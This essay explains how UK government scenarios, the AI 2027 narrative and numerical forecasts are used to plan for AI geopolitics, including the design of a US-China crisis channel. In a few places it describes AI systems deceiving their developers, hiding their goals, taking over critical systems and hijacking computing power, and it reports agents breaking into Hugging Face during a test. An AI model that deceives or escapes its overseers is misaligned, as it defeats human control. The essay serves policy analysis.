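A war over Taiwan, new chip controls and a breakthrough in AI could each change the others, so a government preparing for 2030 cannot plan for them one at a time. Instead, planners often use scenarios, which are detailed accounts of several different futures. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has produced two sets of scenarios about AI in 2030, one in 2023 and one in June 2026.

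### How the office builds its scenarios

The first set appeared in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). Officials prepared it quickly for the Bletchley Park summit, with advice from more than 70 experts, in four steps:

1. Pick the critical uncertainties. The team listed 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitical context.
2. Define two extremes for each. At the cooperative end of geopolitics, countries share resources, align their rules and have less conflict. At the other end, they withhold resources, their rules diverge, and conflict disrupts supply chains more often.
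3. Remove incoherent combinations. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and dropped combinations that clashed, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.
4. Write a narrative for each of the five, describing the world in 2030 and the events that led there.

The third step depends heavily on a few judgements. Suppose the team had decided that very capable AI and close global cooperation could not occur together. That would remove eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three outcomes could each still go either way. If that one judgement were mistaken, planners could be unprepared for a quarter of the possible futures.

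The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so the share of scenarios with a given outcome does not show how likely that outcome is. If four out of five scenarios featured poor cooperation, that would not make poor cooperation 80 percent likely.

In 2026 the Government Office for Science kept the method but used six uncertainties, because it separated job losses from the adoption of AI. It also renamed geopolitics "global cooperation". It had already rated the 2023 scenarios from 1 to 5, and in 2026 it defined what 1 and 5 meant for each uncertainty.

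The meanings of the scores have changed more. A 1 for capability now means AI substantially better than today's. A 5 for cooperation means that nations agree on shared AI standards but still compete and build military AI, which is less ambitious than the cooperative extreme of 2023.

### The five scenarios of 2026

The table gives the scores from the headings of the 2026 narratives:

| Scenario | Capability | Cooperation | Geopolitical story |
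|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | Rivalry and trade controls continue. States launch frequent AI cyberattacks, but good defences prevent serious escalation. |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | The world is largely split into American and Chinese spheres. Conflict in East Asia and export controls limit compute, and China gains power over countries that depend on its models. |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | After dangerous incidents, allies agree on safety standards. Compliance is partial and hard to check. |
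| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | A few technology powers control advanced AI. Other countries' access can depend on their political alignment. |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | An arms race is as tense as the Cold War. States act recklessly because even a small lead could leave a rival defenceless. |

The score for Augmented Growth is slightly uncertain, because the description of its chart puts cooperation at about 4. Either score makes the scenario look more hopeful than it is, because the allies it names are the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. None of the five scenarios clearly describes a working agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI, the kind of cooperation that would matter most.

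Take-Off and Transformation Economy both score 1, though they are very different scenarios. In Take-Off, countries like Britain need protection from a war that might start by mistake, while in Transformation Economy they mainly need a second supplier and some bargaining power. The scenarios get the same score because the scale combines agreements on AI, armed conflict and supply chains, which do not always improve or worsen together. In late 2026, for example, the United States and China were holding talks on AI while the United States tightened its chip controls. A planner who cares about geopolitics would do better to score the three parts separately.

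### The geopolitics of the 2023 scenarios

None of the 2023 scenarios scored above 3 for cooperation, partly because GO-Science deliberately left out benign futures to give policymakers problems to solve.

Of the scenarios, AI "Wild West" focuses most on authoritarian states. In this scenario, they make breakthroughs using data from their own public services and surveillance, then sell capable models abroad at low prices. People begin to use these models for espionage and political interference. British businesses lose trade secrets to other nations on a large scale, and state and criminal groups clone voices and faces. Democracies might agree on a response, but their differences with other blocs remain.

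Conflict is more prominent in two other scenarios. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, international tension disrupts chip supplies, and powerful open-source agents later give states new cyber and military abilities, which lead to clashes between groups of countries. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, governments race to develop AI and Western countries start making more of their own advanced chips. This reduces their dependence on other regions but raises the risk of war, because each side would lose less if trade were interrupted.

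Cooperation is a little better in the remaining two scenarios. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, governments and companies make some progress on safety together, then disagree about how to control a system that may match people at almost any task. AI Disappoints has the highest score, 3. In that scenario, AI improves slowly, and worsening climate change and some harm from AI make governments more willing to work together.

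Events have already overtaken several of these assumptions:

- In AI "Wild West", large businesses and the public sector avoid models from authoritarian states. In reality, Airbnb and other American companies run Chinese models, and Singapore's national AI programme has adopted one.
- The same scenario attributes authoritarian states' breakthroughs to data from domestic surveillance. The debate about China's progress has instead been mostly about cheap training and distillation.
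- In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers build agents in the late 2020s that hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks. In July 2026 a closed laboratory's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.
- AI Disappoints begins with an investment bust in 2025. Investment instead grew very quickly.
- The 2023 team thought that cooperation on climate change might spread to AI. The United States left the Paris climate agreement again in January 2026, and its talks with China on AI revived a few months later for other reasons.

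The 2023 scenarios were not predictions, but their differences from later events matter to anyone who tested a plan against them. For instance, a ministry that prepared for rogue agents by watching open-source developers would have been watching the wrong place in July 2026. The AI "Wild West" scenario matches events best overall. Cheap Chinese models did spread, and hackers have used them, though state-linked groups have also relied on American models.

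### Whether more capable AI makes cooperation harder

Experts at the 2023 workshops thought highly capable AI fitted best with low cooperation, because such AI could start an arms race. The Government Office for Science still linked the two in 2026 and wrote that an arms race was already visible. But it added that very capable systems could also bring countries together, as might poor security.

Both effects appeared in 2026. Alarm about Mythos Preview helped revive US-China talks in the spring, and in November the United States restricted access to rented chips to hold back Chinese models.

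A capable model probably encourages cooperation when both governments fear the same thing, such as criminals attacking their banks, and discourages it when each fears what the other will do with the model. Mythos caused both fears. The agreements that followed dealt mostly with the shared fear, which suggests that governments cooperate most easily on dangers from third parties.

The order of events may matter as much as the level of capability. In Augmented Growth, serious incidents happen early enough for governments to respond together. In Take-Off, an arms race is already under way when the warnings come, and officials dismiss them. Checking whether pairs of outcomes can exist together in 2030 does not capture this difference well, because whether two outcomes are compatible may depend on which came first. The written narratives can add the order of events, but only for the combinations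 that remain after the third step.

### AI 2027

AI 2027 consists almost entirely of a sequence of events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. Its authors wrote their account of the coming years in short steps, asking at each point what would probably happen next, instead of starting with a table of uncertainties. They also tested their ideas in war games.

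The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of its best model, and the United States responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese project. OpenBrain keeps automating its own research. Later that year its staff find signs that a newer model is deceiving them, and a small committee has to decide whether to stop using it.

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because China is only months behind, and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down and replaces the model with one that people can monitor more easily, and the United States later makes a deal with China.

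Like the first ending, Take-Off has an American partnership between government and companies, a Chinese state project close behind, and an AI that hides its goals. Theft is only one of many worries in Take-Off, but it drives much of the plot in AI 2027. There, theft shrinks the American lead and so makes a pause look too risky just when one is most needed, which is the same logic as in the race models.

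No theft of this kind has been publicly proven. That weakens AI 2027 as a prediction but weakens its argument less, because distillation or China's own research could also shrink the American lead. Better security at an American laboratory might improve safety as well as secrecy, if the company used the lead it protected to make its systems safer.

A detailed story is easy to remember, which makes it seem more likely than it is. If a plot has five main steps and each has a 70 percent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. *AI 2027* allowed for this by describing 2027 as a plausible date for the most dramatic advances, while the forecasters' median estimates were somewhat later.

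Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. An official could finish the scenario determined to protect model weights and prepare for a pause, or more convinced that China is about to catch up and that America must hurry. It was meant to encourage the first response, but readers in Washington or Beijing could react differently.

### Forecasts of war and agreement

Some forecasters give odds, but the figures for Taiwan are easy to misread. Bloomberg Economics assigns low probabilities to war and a full blockade. Yet in an Atlantic Council survey of strategists and other experts, published in February 2025, 65 percent agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years.

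The survey result is the share of respondents who agreed, not a probability. If everyone who agreed thought the chance was 55 percent and everyone else thought it was 10 percent, the average estimate would be about 39 percent.

The risk of war also depends on the period considered. A constant risk of 3 percent a year amounts to 14 percent over five years and 26 percent over ten. Someone who calls war unlikely next year may therefore agree with someone who worries about the next decade.

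An agreement on AI is harder to forecast because it is harder to define. Kyle Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely, but he gives no probability that anyone could later check. Even a forecast with a probability can be hard to check. Suppose a forecaster had said in January 2026 that there was a 20 percent chance the United States and China would agree by December to limit military AI. Scott Bessent says that they did so in Shenzhen, but neither government has published the text, so the forecaster could not be sure whether the event had happened.

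A better question is whether both governments will publish the same commitment by a specified date. This is less interesting, because they could publish the commitment and ignore it, but it would have a definite answer.

*Future risks of frontier AI* calls numerical forecasting a limited tool because it often overestimates or underestimates technological progress, can draw on too narrow a group of experts, and may leave out laws, public attitudes and what people could do by combining AI systems. The paper says forecasting works better together with qualitative judgement. Experts interviewed for the paper gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for the first AI to match people at most mental tasks, and some did not think it would ever arrive.

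### A channel that fails when it is needed

Even invented odds can reveal a weakness in a plan. Consider an incident channel between the United States and China, and suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a severe crisis between them over the next few years. The channel survives with probability 0.8 if relations stay calm and 0.3 if the crisis comes. These numbers are made up, but China's suspension of military talks in 2022 is a reason to expect a large difference between the two. The overall chance of survival is

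(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.65.

The channel has a 70 percent chance of failing in a crisis, when each government is most likely to mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack. The chance of a crisis with no channel is 21 percent. An official could truthfully report that the channel will probably survive, but that report would leave out this risk.

Suppose the governments can make only one improvement. They could add staff and hold more regular meetings, which would raise the channel's chance of surviving a calm period from 0.8 to 0.95, or they could protect it against a crisis, which would raise its chance of surviving one from 0.3 to 0.6.

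| Design | Overall survival | Chance of a crisis with no channel |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 21% |
| More reliable in calm | 75.5% | 21% |
| More reliable in a crisis | 74% | 12% |

Going by overall survival, the governments would choose the first improvement, which does nothing for a crisis. The averages are also fragile. If c is the chance of a crisis, the first improvement gives the higher average only when

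0.15(1 − c) > 0.3c,

which means when c is below one-third. Nobody can tell a 30 percent chance of a crisis from a 35 percent chance. But the second improvement leaves the governments less exposed in a crisis whatever c is, so they can prefer it for that purpose without agreeing on the odds.

Designers of a channel between the two governments would therefore plan first for a week when all other contact breaks down. The governments could state in advance that the channel will stay open when they suspend other talks, and keep it separate from the trade negotiations. They could also practise using it in a simulated crisis and ask a third country to pass on messages if direct contact stops. Using a third country takes few resources and does not depend on either side keeping a promise when it is angry.

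A crisis channel does not guarantee that anyone will answer. After the Hainan collision in 2001, for example, calls went unanswered. Regular meetings in calm periods also help prepare for a crisis, but planners should not treat them as proof that the channel would work in one.

### Scenarios or odds

The Government Office for Science recommends three ways to use its five scenarios. Planners can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. They can also test a policy in all five scenarios, or add a sudden shock and see what fails.

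Testing the same incident channel in the 2026 scenarios reveals problems that a survival rate would not show. In Slow Burn, AI cyberattacks are so common that important warnings could get lost among routine ones. In Open Frontier, many countries have developers near the frontier, so a line between two capitals would not cover many of the incidents. In Augmented Growth, governments suspect one another of breaking safety standards and may want to use the channel for accusations. In Transformation Economy, Britain depends on foreign AI but would not be connected to the line. In Take-Off, automated systems may act before an official can make a call, and a deceptive AI controls critical systems, possibly including those that carry the call.

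Planners lose this benefit if they use only the scenarios that suit them. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the five scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) because it wanted to assume advanced AI. This was reasonable for studying how AI might change hospitals, but it left out Open Frontier, in which conflict in East Asia cuts the supply of computing power. A hospital that had come to rely on AI would need a plan for such a shortage.

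Scenarios also lack the odds that forecasts give, so a minister cannot tell how much to spend on each danger and may give all five the same weight or prepare for the most frightening. Planners learn little when a scenario does not happen, because they never claimed it would. Forecasters who give probabilities for many clear questions can check them against what happened and improve.

The office has made some judgements of likelihood. In 2023 the team removed combinations that it found implausible. In 2026 the office listed universal support for safety standards among the developments it does not expect, in a section on low-probability shocks. Stating these rough odds as numerical ranges instead of in words would let other people challenge them, but it could also make a guess look like a measurement.

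Forecasts are most useful for short-term questions with clear answers, such as whether the US–China trade truce will lapse in January. Scenarios are better for finding what a plan has overlooked, especially when the worst dangers come from several things going wrong together. Planners can often decide what to pay for without a precise forecast, by asking how likely an event would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. If a backup line cost $2 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage in a crisis, it would be worth building if the chance of a crisis were above 0.2 percent. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 5 percent or 40 percent could still agree to build it.
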